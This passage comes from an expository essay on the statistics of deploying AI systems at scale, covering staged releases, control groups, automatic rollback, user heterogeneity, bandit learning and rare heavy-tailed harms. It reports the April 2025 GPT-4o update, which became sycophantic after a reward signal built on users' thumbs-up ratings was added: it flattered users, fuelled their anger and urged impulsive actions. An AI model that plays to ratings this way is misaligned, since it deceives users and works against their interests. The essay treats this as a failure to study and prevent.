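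In these studies, every model answers the same questions, whereas deployed instances mostly work on different tasks. A shared misunderstanding of Colombian law harms only the users who ask about that law, so the correlation across all of a product's traffic is probably much lower than 0.4 or 0.6. Those high figures apply when many instances face the same situation, or when a flaw affects nearly every task.

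Financial markets put many instances in the same situation. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and separated each model's response to mispricing from the rest of its behaviour. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of the rest by only about half. More capable models behaved more alike, but this finding is based on 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models, so the pairs aren't independent.

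In simulated markets, this similarity was useful as long as the models had accurate information. Prices stayed closer to the asset's true value when more of the traders were language models. Ross and colleagues then gave every model commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The models were all making the same mistake at the same time, so adding more of them made prices less accurate.

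### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and introduced a flaw that affects nearly every task. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from 29 April, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

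OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's responses. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

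Before release, offline tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small A/B test, which compares versions on randomly assigned users, suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it specifically. It released the update based on the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

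The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

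A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake. The test measured whether users liked the answers, and adding users would only have made that measurement more precise. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Parallel deployment to hundreds of millions of users provided a great deal of data about one policy, but the measured reward was a poor guide to that policy's value.

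The scale of deployment helped OpenAI recognise the problem within about three days, but by then every user of the default model had been exposed to it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

### Staged release

A company can limit the harm from a shared mistake by releasing an update to a small group first and enlarging the group as evidence comes in. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) shows how to choose the size of each stage. The company sets a budget for the total loss and the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it, and the method finds the largest group that satisfies both limits.

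Suppose the operator expects a new version to make no difference to acceptance on average, but is uncertain about its effect by a standard deviation of τ. If m requests go to the new version, the total number of acceptances gained or lost has

Variance = m²τ² + 2mσ².

The first term contains m² because every request on the new version shares the same unknown effect. The second term describes the separate chance variation in each request, under both the new version and the old one. If τ is 5 percentage points, σ² is 0.21 and the operator will accept a 1% chance of losing more than 10,000 acceptances, the first stage can contain about 86,000 requests. At that size, the standard deviation is 4,300 acceptances from the shared effect and only 190 from the individual variation.

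If those requests show no difference and a large comparison group is available, the uncertainty about the effect falls to about 0.16 points. The next stage can then contain about 2.7 million requests, roughly thirty times as many. Each stage makes the next one safer, as long as the harm appears in the outcome the operator measures.

This protection delays the release of good features. Li and colleagues note that such delays become expensive for companies that release thousands of features a year. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) lets the operator adjust the trade-off between protection and delay by setting one number, the risk allowed at each stage.

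For a product with heavy traffic, staging is slow because some harms take days to notice. Tab receives 86,000 requests in less than twenty seconds, but OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. If each release had to wait that long, and training couldn't continue in the meantime, Tab would make about 120 releases a year instead of more than 4,000.

Overlapping the stages of successive releases recovers some of that speed. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, reported more than 50 releases of one system in seven days, often with several moving through their stages at once. A learning system could do the same, but each checkpoint would have to be trained before the full effects of the previous ones were known. This would restore the number of releases, but a round that had to wait for the previous round's results would still take three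 days.

Developers of the most capable models now use long stages. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally for weeks before launching it in September 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a further stage in which selected customers received the model before its broad release. Later that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects users completely from its mistakes, but it also leaves the company without data from public use.

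### Held-back control groups

A staged release gives a fair comparison only if the operator chooses the groups at random and keeps some users on the old version at the same time. Many companies begin with employees or non-paying customers. This reveals crashes, but these people may differ from later users in ways that affect the results.

The control group is most useful when several things change together. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to a coding agent in March and April 2026. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default. The second contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model's code worse. The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a vague general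 decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

Withholding each change from a randomly chosen group would have made the effects easier to separate. Anthropic's account also shows a risk of running many experiments at once, because two unrelated ones made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised longer observation periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work.

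Users in a control group miss the benefit of a good release. If Tab kept 1% of its requests on an old version and the new version's acceptance rate were 0.3 percentage points higher, it would lose about 12,000 acceptances a day, assuming that every request displayed a suggestion. An even split would lose 600,000. Li and colleagues still aim for an even split during testing because it gives the most precise comparison for a fixed total number of users. With Tab's traffic, a much smaller control group would usually be precise enough. Data from the control group would also be less useful for training the next checkpoint, because it would come from an old policy.

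### Several model versions at once

An operator can run several versions permanently to limit how many users share a mistake. If ten versions each serve a tenth of users, a flaw in one version reaches only a tenth of them. The operator also tries ten policies at a time instead of one.

Separate versions can help discovery too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated 1,000 people choosing greedily, one after another, between two options. When everyone saw the same record, the whole population could get stuck on the worse option. When people belonged to separate groups with their own records, some groups usually kept trying the better one, so the combined data identified it more often. Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds in general over a long enough period.

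However, this advantage depends on the versions never exploring deliberately. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness, or enough variety among users, can prevent the same failure in a shared system. In their hiring simulations, a shared system that started with all the groups' information identified good candidates about as well as the separate groups did, and it made better choices along the way. An operator who already randomizes therefore has less to gain from keeping the versions' data apart.

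Separation also reduces the data available to each version. If ten versions learn only from their own users, each has a tenth of the data, and its estimates have standard errors about three times as large. Pooling the data avoids this, but versions that share training data and reward signals may also share their worst flaws. If OpenAI had trained ten versions of GPT-4o on the same thumbs-up ratings, all ten might have become sycophantic.

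Using models from different companies adds variety, but the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found suggest that the models are still far from independent. Using several companies protects better against outages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI systems, says that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A failure at one company therefore need not stop every product built on its models.

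### Automatic rollback

Monitoring software can restore the previous version as soon as a measured outcome crosses a limit. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company extended this protection to more of its systems after two incidents. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to a machine-learning system that detects bots caused failures across its network for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change to a security tool disrupted 28% of the applications it served for about 25 minutes. In both cases, Cloudflare had sent the change to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

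Cloudflare already released new software in stages and reversed it automatically if something went wrong, but it had not done the same for changes in settings. It has since done so for products that handle customer traffic. Cloudflare expects that if the November update happened again, the system would detect the failure after it affected only a small percentage of traffic.

False alarms account for part of the lost speed. If Tab made sixteen releases a day and its monitors wrongly rejected 1% of good ones, it would lose a good release about once every six days. Stricter limits would catch more harmful releases but reject more good ones. An operator who reverses a harmful release also has to decide what to do with the data it produced, since training on that data could bring the same behaviour back.

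Automatic rollback works best for failures that are quick and easy to measure, such as crashes and error pages. If OpenAI had tied rollback to user ratings, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might well have stayed in place, because the users who tested it appeared to like it.

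## Adjusting for differences between users

An average effect is a good guide if an answer that suits one programmer also suits the rest. When users want different things, an operator can measure the average precisely and still make the wrong choice for many of them.

### An average of zero

Suppose an untried answer raises acceptance by 1 percentage point among 90% of programmers and lowers it by 9 points among the other 10%, who maintain older code. The average effect is

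0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

A test will probably find no difference, whether it has 183,000 exploratory trials or 400 million. Yet overall acceptance would rise by 0.9 points if the assistant gave each group the answer that suits it. At Tab's 400 million requests a day, that would be 3.6 million more acceptances a day, assuming every request displayed a suggestion. If the operator concludes that the choice doesn't matter and releases the new answer to everyone, the larger group gains 3.6 million acceptances a day and the smaller group loses the same number.

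The raw records may not show this. If everyone accepts the familiar answer 30% of the time, the larger group accepts the new one 31% of the time and the smaller group 21%, so the overall rate is still 30%. When each programmer sees the new answer only once and the operator knows nothing else about them, the records look the same as if everyone accepted the new answer 30% of the time. To find the two groups, the operator needs repeated trials on the same people or a trait that separates the groups, such as the age of the code.

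If the operator knows the trait, the earlier sample-size formula applies to each group separately. A group that makes a tenth of the requests gets a tenth of the exploratory trials, so measuring an effect of a given size in that group takes ten times as much total traffic.

| Effect to detect | Trials needed in the group | Exploratory trials overall | Time at 400 million requests a day and a rate of 0.1% |
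|---|---|---|---|
| −9 points in the smaller group | about 200 | about 2,000 | 7 minutes |
| +1 point in the larger group | 16,500 | 18,300 | 1 hour |
| 0.3 points in the larger group | 183,000 | 203,000 | 12 hours |
| 0.3 points in the smaller group | 183,000 | 1.83 million | 4 to 5 days |

An operator that knows which groups to compare therefore needs little data to find large opposite effects. Searching for the right groups takes more data. Ten yes-or-no traits divide programmers into 1,024 groups. If these are equally large, detecting a 0.3-point effect in each would take about 15 months, and at 5% significance about 50 of them would show an effect by chance.

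Treating each programmer as a group of one takes even longer. At an exploration rate of 0.1%, a programmer who makes 100 requests a day sees the new answer once every ten days. Collecting the 200 trials needed to detect a loss of 9 points would take more than five years, while an even split between the two answers would detect the same loss in about eight days. Millions of other users shorten this wait only if their responses help to predict this programmer's, so caution in each interaction does slow learning about individual tastes.

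### Pooling and splitting

An operator who pools the data uses the overall average as the estimate for every group. That estimate is biased for any group whose true effect differs from the average, and more data won't remove the bias. Estimating each group's effect from its own trials avoids this bias but leaves more random error.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across groups and n the number of exploratory trials in one group. If the overall average is almost exact, pooling has an average squared error of τ² and splitting has one of σ²/n. Splitting is better when

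n > σ²/τ².

In the two-group example, τ is 3 points when groups are weighted by size. With σ² at 0.21, splitting becomes better after about 233 trials. If τ were 0.3 points, it would take about 23,000.

Statisticians often combine the two estimates using *partial pooling*, which gives the group's own average a weight of n/(n + σ²/τ²) and the overall average the rest. The table shows each method's typical error, in percentage points, when τ is 3.

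| Trials in the group | Weight on its own data | Pooling | Splitting | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 3.0 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| 233 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 99% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error on average across groups, but it can give the operator a badly wrong estimate for an unusual group. For the programmers who lose 9 points, the estimate would typically be a loss of 4.5 points with 233 trials and 0.4 points with ten.

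Grouping similar users is another compromise. YouTube's video recommender, for example, shares data within clusters of users. Larger clusters provide more data but hide more differences.

A system can also share only part of what it learns. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide users' replies to a language model into separate comments and sort these into three types. Only a "fix" justifies changing the model's default behaviour, because it identifies something that any good answer to the task needs, such as a correct fact. A "spec" asks for something that suits the particular case, such as an analogy about kitchens. The remaining comments give no reliable direction for improvement. In feedback from real conversations, one of their models classified 19% of comments as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as unusable.

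Li, Pan and colleagues then train two small add-ons to the same model. A generalist learns from the fixes and writes the answer. A specialist learns from the specs and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. With this setup, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on an instruction-following test. The score fell to 67.6% when they trained the generalist on both types of comment instead, and to 57.6% when they kept the specialist but trained it only on cases that needed a change. Learning when a special request doesn't apply therefore mattered more in this test than separating the two types of comment. The specialist sees the task and the draft answer but has no record of the user's tastes, so it can't help when two people want different answers to the same request.

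### When more users still help

Regret per agent falls as 1/√N when N agents share their data, face the same environment and want the same things. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, keep the environment the same but give each agent its own rewards. The agents pool their observations of what each action leads to, while each learns its own rewards from its own experience. Leaving out logarithms, the bound is

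Regret per agent ≤ constant × (D√S/√N + 1) × √(SAT).

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D measures how hard it is to get around the environment. It is the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two situations that are furthest apart.

The √N term, which comes from learning how the environment works, shrinks as agents join, while the 1, which comes from each agent's own rewards, stays the same. Tuynman and Ortner state the 1/√N rate for teams of fewer than D√S agents, which is 2,000 if D is 20 and S is 10,000. That limit is conservative, because in the formula the 1 becomes the larger term only above D²S agents, or 4 million in this example. Beyond that, more agents barely improve the bound. If all the agents have the same rewards, they can pool their reward observations too, and the 1/√N rate holds for any number of agents.

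Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026), in *Exploration via Exploitation*, show that the 1/√N rate also holds if agents have completely different rewards but know them in advance. Each agent then needs to learn only how the environment works, which is the same for all of them. Each agent still incurs a small start-up penalty, however many agents there are. Woo and colleagues contrast this with methods that find one policy for everybody, which may be far from the best policy for any individual agent.

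A coding assistant combines both cases. The effect of a change on a program doesn't depend on who asked for it, so the assistant can learn how code behaves from the data of millions of programmers. If a request states clearly what the programmer wants, the assistant is close to the situation Woo and colleagues analyse. If some preferences are unstated, the assistant must learn them from that programmer or from similar ones.

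Regret bounds can grow faster when each agent's rewards must be learned separately. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers agents that choose among the same options but value them differently, and measures success by a formula that favours fair outcomes. Under the same measure, earlier methods for agents with identical rewards could pool all observations and keep regret over T rounds proportional to √T. When rewards differ, each agent has to rely on its own observations, and the paper's bound grows as T^(3/4). For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, though the constants in the two bounds also differ.

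Users also join and leave. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) analyses a system meant to choose the best option for its current population as a whole. Each newcomer adds regret in proportion to the error in the system's initial estimate of their tastes. Xu proves that no method can avoid this in the worst case, because a newcomer may leave before the system has learned anything about them.

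The best option can also change when the product attracts different customers, even if no individual's tastes change, so an old result can become wrong. In the two-group example, the average effect of the new answer becomes a loss of 0.1 points if the smaller group grows from 10% to 11% of programmers, and a gain of 0.1 points if it shrinks to 9%.

Xu shows that data from departed users remain useful if tastes vary smoothly with traits the system can observe when a user arrives. If d traits matter, the guarantee that average regret approaches zero requires a smoothness parameter above d/2, which is 1 for two traits and 10 for twenty. Pooling is therefore easiest to justify when a few visible traits explain most of the differences between users.

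### Learning without deliberate exploration

Differences between users can also help a system learn, because a greedy policy that picks the answer that looks best for each user still collects varied data.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that differences between users can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In their model, a list of numbers describes each user, and an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The system estimates the weights from past outcomes and gives each user the option with the higher predicted reward. With two options and sufficiently diverse users, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of users, which is the best rate any method can achieve in this setting.

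The condition on users is called *covariate diversity*. Any mistaken set of weights makes one option look better for some users and the other look better for the rest. Covariate diversity requires each group to contain a minimum share of users and to vary in every trait, so each option keeps receiving data that can correct its weights.

The condition fails if an option has an advantage or disadvantage that is the same for everyone. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the untried answer is 20 points worse for every programmer, that answer may not look better for anyone, in which case the assistant never gives it again. The proof also doesn't cover more than two options. Bastani and colleagues show that in both cases a greedy policy may still succeed, but it can also settle permanently on the wrong choices.

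They therefore propose Greedy-First, a method that starts without exploring and repeatedly checks whether each option's data are accumulating enough variety. If any option's data are not, the method switches to a standard algorithm that explores on purpose. In simulations that added a constant term to violate the diversity condition, Greedy-First switched in 69 of 1,000 runs under one set of assumptions and 139 of 1,000 under another. Its average regret was lower than that of both the purely greedy policy, which failed in some runs, and a method that always explored.

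Greedy policies often do well on real data. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which a greedy policy had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In their own tests on four medical datasets, the greedy policy was among the best on two, got stuck on a third and had the lowest regret on the fourth, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

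But in the warfarin test, the greedy policy never gave anyone a high dose, though a few patients needed one. Its regret was still the lowest because the test counted every wrong dose equally and ended before exploration could reduce total regret. Greedy-First detected the missing data, switched to exploring and had higher regret by the end of the test. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy policy would have performed poorly if mistakes for high-dose patients had counted more heavily.

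Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identify exactly when a greedy policy can get stuck in problems with a finite list of possible reward models. They call the cause a *decoy*, a false model that favours the wrong option but correctly predicts that option's reward. In the earlier example, the acceptance rate is 60% for the familiar answer and 70% for the untried one. A model that gets the first rate right but puts the second at 50% is a decoy, because no outcome of the familiar answer contradicts it.

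If no decoy exists, learning the wrong option's reward is enough to show that it is wrong, and almost any sensible algorithm will succeed. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common in most standard problems where all users are alike. When users differ, success seems to require both diverse users and a reward that follows a formula with a limited number of unknowns, such as a weighted sum. If the only known pattern is that similar users have similar tastes, the greedy policy can fail in almost every case. However, the chance of getting stuck may be very small, and the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

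Different goals can also supply variety. Woo and colleagues simulated up to 128 agents that shared an environment but had different rewards, and each acted greedily on its own. One or four greedy agents got stuck, and a single greedy agent had about twice the regret of one that explored. With 16 or 64, the greedy agents matched agents that explored deliberately, and with 128 they did better because they didn't lose reward to exploration at the start. Adding agents with the same goal didn't have this effect. When 64 agents had identical rewards, they kept visiting a narrow set of situations, while 64 with different rewards spread out almost evenly.

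The theorem replaces the number of agents, M, with Mλ, where λ is the average share of agents that visit the least-visited combination of situation and action. With 1,000 agents and a λ of 0.001, each round gives one observation of that combination on average. If λ is zero, adding agents with the same mix of goals still gives none. The guarantee requires every action to look best to some agents, even while their estimates are wrong. A coding assistant that never deletes files is unlikely to meet this condition, and its operator wouldn't want deleting files to look best to any of the agents.

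### Who bears the cost and who gains

Exploring both groups at the same rate spreads the risk evenly over requests but gives the operator little information about the smaller group. To measure both groups equally precisely in the two-group example, the assistant has to give the untried answer to members of the smaller group nine times as often as to members of the larger group. At a rate of 0.9% instead of 0.1%, it would collect the smaller group's 183,000 trials in about half a day instead of four to five days. The group would lose about 16,500 acceptances at either rate, unless the operator noticed the large loss and stopped early. The higher rate produces a result sooner and spares the larger group unnecessary trials, but each member of the smaller group faces more experiments per day.

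The larger group's data can also change which experiments the smaller group receives. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with drivers crossing a river by one of two bridges. The larger group, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the smaller group, 19 in 20 drivers can reach only the bottom bridge, and the rest can use either. The system is told which bridges each driver can reach and has to learn which bridge is faster.

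With everyone's data, an optimistic algorithm learns a lot about the top bridge but remains uncertain about the bottom one, so it sends minority drivers over the bottom bridge when they can take either. With only the minority's data, the algorithm has more data on the bottom bridge and sends these drivers over the top one. If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence hurts the minority, whose total regret grows as √T, where T is the number of drivers, instead of staying below a constant. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority by the same amount.

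Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do as well for the minority as the better of these two arrangements, because it has no way to determine in advance which case applies. The loss in their example is small. The bridges differ in reward by 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers, so with a million drivers the difference is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,500 of those drivers have a choice of bridge, and they would lose 2.5 units of reward in total if they all took the slower one. The result shows that more data from one group can harm another even when the same policy is best for both, but it doesn't show that the harm is large in real products.

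The harm almost disappears under a greedy policy if users' circumstances vary enough. Raghavan and colleagues prove that, with enough variation, a greedy policy that updates in small batches serves the minority nearly as well as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm uses only the minority's data or everyone's. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of traits, with the same weights for everyone. For this to hold in the example with gains of 1 point and losses of 9, the system must record the age of the code or another trait that separates the groups.

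### When only some users give feedback

The calculations so far also assume that the system observes an outcome for every trial. Tab does so for nearly every suggestion it displays, but chat systems often rely on ratings or comments from the few users who choose to give them.

Suppose both groups of programmers rate the familiar and the new answer accurately, but not equally often. The larger group rates 1% of answers, while the smaller group, which the new answer annoys, rates 5%. The smaller group then supplies 36% of the ratings, and the new answer appears to be 2.6 points worse on average. If the rates are swapped, it appears to be 0.8 points better. The true average difference is zero in both cases, and collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

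If the operator knows how often each group responds, it can correct this error by giving more weight to ratings from the group that responds less. As with off-policy estimation, the correction becomes unstable when a group rarely responds and impossible when it never does. It also fails if satisfaction affects who responds. Suppose 80% of users like each of two versions, and users of the old version rate 2% of answers whether or not they are satisfied. If a warmer tone encourages satisfied users of the new version to rate 3%, approval among the ratings rises from 80% to 86%, even though the same share of users like it. Assigning the versions at random doesn't prevent this, because the version affects who rates. Ratings of this type were among the signals behind the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

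Noise in feedback is easier to overcome with scale. Suppose half of all ratings contain no information about the difference between two answers. If the operator can recognise and discard them, the test needs twice as many ratings. If not, the uninformative ratings halve the measured difference, and the test needs about four times as many, or 732,000 instead of 183,000.

Written feedback can be about this noisy. Li, Pan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether users' replies were relevant, identified a problem, and were specific enough to act on. Replies met all three criteria in 50% of tasks from real conversations, compared with 97% when another language model played the user. Matching the two sets by type of task raised the first figure to 54% and left the second at 97%. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how much a deployed system can learn from the same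 number of replies. The real conversations came from a collection chosen because it contained feedback, so they don't show what silent users thought.

An operator can check for selection in voluntary ratings by asking a random sample of users for theirs. With replies from 10,000 programmers for each version, the estimated difference in approval would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. That is a quarter of the 2.6-point error in the example above, which would persist even with a hundred million voluntary ratings. Most of the sample has to reply, because the survey would have the same problem if annoyed programmers ignored it.

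## Setting limits for rare and severe harm

Acceptance rates and ratings measure outcomes that occur thousands of times an hour. An assistant might leak a password or wipe a disk only once in millions of requests, so an operator can finish an acceptance test without seeing either. Before running the test, the operator needs to know how many such harms to expect and how bad the worst one could be.

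### How many harms to expect

The expected number is a simple product:

Expected harms = N × ε × p,

where N is the number of interactions, ε the exploration rate and p the probability that one exploratory trial causes the harm. A system with a billion interactions a day and an exploration rate of 1% makes ten million exploratory trials a day. If p is one in ten million, it causes one harm a day on average. At an exploration rate of 0.01%, it causes one every hundred days.

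The familiar behaviour may cause the same harm with probability p₀. The experiment then adds only Nε(p − p₀) harms, and it prevents some if the new behaviour is safer.

Releasing a new answer is often more dangerous than testing it. A test of 183,000 trials can detect a 0.3-point change in acceptance, but it is far too small to reveal the harm when p is one in ten million, because it has about a 98% chance of causing none. If the operator then gives the new answer to everyone, a billion requests a day will cause about a hundred harms a day.

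### What a clean record proves

Suppose n independent trials cause no harm. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when np is about 3, since e^(−3) is 0.0498. If p were higher than 3/n, that chance would be below 5%. So after n trials without an event, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 183,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 61,000.

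A single event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. These bounds assume that monitoring catches every event. If it catches only half, a record with no detected events gives a bound of 6/n.

The table shows how long a system with a billion requests a day takes to collect the necessary trials.

| Limit on p | Harmless trials needed | Time at ε = 1% | Time at ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
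| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 months | 80 years |

As with lost acceptances, the exploration rate doesn't change the expected number of harms. If p is exactly at the limit, the 3/p trials cause three harms on average in every row of the table, and a lower rate only delays them. The delay helps if the operator uses it to investigate the first harm and stop the trials.

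A widely used product also needs a very low limit. If the operator wants at most one harm a year after full release, showing that the product meets this limit takes three years of harmless trials at full traffic, or 300 years if only 1% of traffic is used for exploration. A small experiment before release cannot provide that assurance.

### Evidence from robotaxis

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. There were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

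A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Larger fleets now take much less time. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At its pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Those miles included at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorcyclist who struck a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as it left the road for a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and died in hospital. This death counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically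 significant one.

The evidence is much clearer for more frequent harms. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |

A count of three is uncertain, but its 95% interval reaches only to about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and it required adjustments because people don't report many of their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which made its own adjustments, also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers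 over about 50 million miles. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage, and without mileage, even a record with no crashes can't put an upper limit on the crash rate.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. A version used for one month at the early-2026 pace would drive about 17 million miles. A month without deaths would show only that that version's death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Waymo pools the versions because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and it relies on separate safety checks before each release. Tab's operator has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Each checkpoint handles at most about 33 million requests in its lifetime, so even a perfect record can't show that p is any lower than about one in ten million.

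Robotaxis show that waiting for certainty can be harmful. If Waymo's estimates are right, its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for weighing small short-term risks against larger long-term gains of this kind. Such a comparison requires a baseline that already causes measurable harm and some evidence that the new system causes less. An assistant that tries an unfamiliar command on a customer's database usually has no such baseline or evidence.

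### When a few events dominate the total

Multiplying N, ε and p treats all harms as equally bad. Harm is *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme events account for most of the total, and spreading such harm over many small exposures can make a very large loss more likely.

Suppose the loss from one trial of a coding agent exceeds x dollars with probability 1/√x. One trial in 1,000 then costs more than $1 million, and one in 10,000 costs more than $100 million. To be cautious, the operator replaces one full-size trial with a hundred independent trials, each scaled down to a hundredth of the loss. The total loss now exceeds $1 million if any of the hundred would have cost more than $100 million at full size. The chance of that is about 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%, ten times the original risk.

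More generally, if a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−a), dividing the exposure into n independent parts multiplies the chance of a very large total by about

n^(1 − a).

If a is 2, dividing the exposure into a hundred parts makes a very large loss a hundred times less likely. If a is 1, dividing the exposure doesn't change the likelihood. In the example, a is 0.5, so dividing the exposure makes a very large loss more likely.

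Lowering the exploration rate leaves each trial the same size, but the number of trials still matters. When a is 0.5, the largest loss among n trials typically grows as n². Ten times as many trials then typically produce a total loss about a hundred times as large, so the average loss per trial in a short pilot greatly understates the average in a long one.

Real losses have a limit, which can restore the benefit of spreading. If no full-size loss in the example could exceed $50 million, one part could lose at most $500,000, and the total would pass $1 million only if at least two parts had large losses. The chance of that would be about one in 10,000, a tenth of the risk from a single full trial. Spreading therefore reduces the risk once there are enough independent parts relative to the largest possible loss. Ibragimov and Walden argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be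 large* (2007) that a model with unlimited heavy-tailed losses can be a reasonable approximation when there are too few parts.

Insurers face this problem with earthquakes and hurricanes. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model a market that is large enough to share such risks fully, but where insurers may still decline to offer cover or share risks with one another. This "trap" can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and each insurer's liability is limited. The paper suggests that a central agency may help coordinate the insurers. For an operator, this means that spreading a risk a little can be worse than not spreading it at all, even when spreading it widely enough would make it manageable.

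Spreading risk also requires losses to have separate causes. Floods in two randomly chosen US counties have almost no correlation, but Legal Planet's *insurance in a complex world* (2009) explains that a pattern appears when an insurer combines 500 counties, because large weather systems link distant places. Failures in deployed instances can also share a cause. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

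The operator can rarely tell from experience which value of a applies, since a depends on extreme events that may not have happened yet.

### Harm that allows no second trial

Estimating the rate of a harm requires the harm to happen, usually several times, so repetition is a poor way to learn about harms that an operator cannot reverse, such as a death or the publication of private data. The 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would give a fairly precise death rate, but nobody would run an experiment to collect them. A single leak could expose every customer's records while providing only one observation.

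A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when the harm would end the product. If ten products each had a 50% chance of causing a scandal that ended them in their first year, about five would survive, all with clean records. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that the risk was low. To limit such harm, an operator has to either find evidence of the risk before the event or make the event impossible.

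### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

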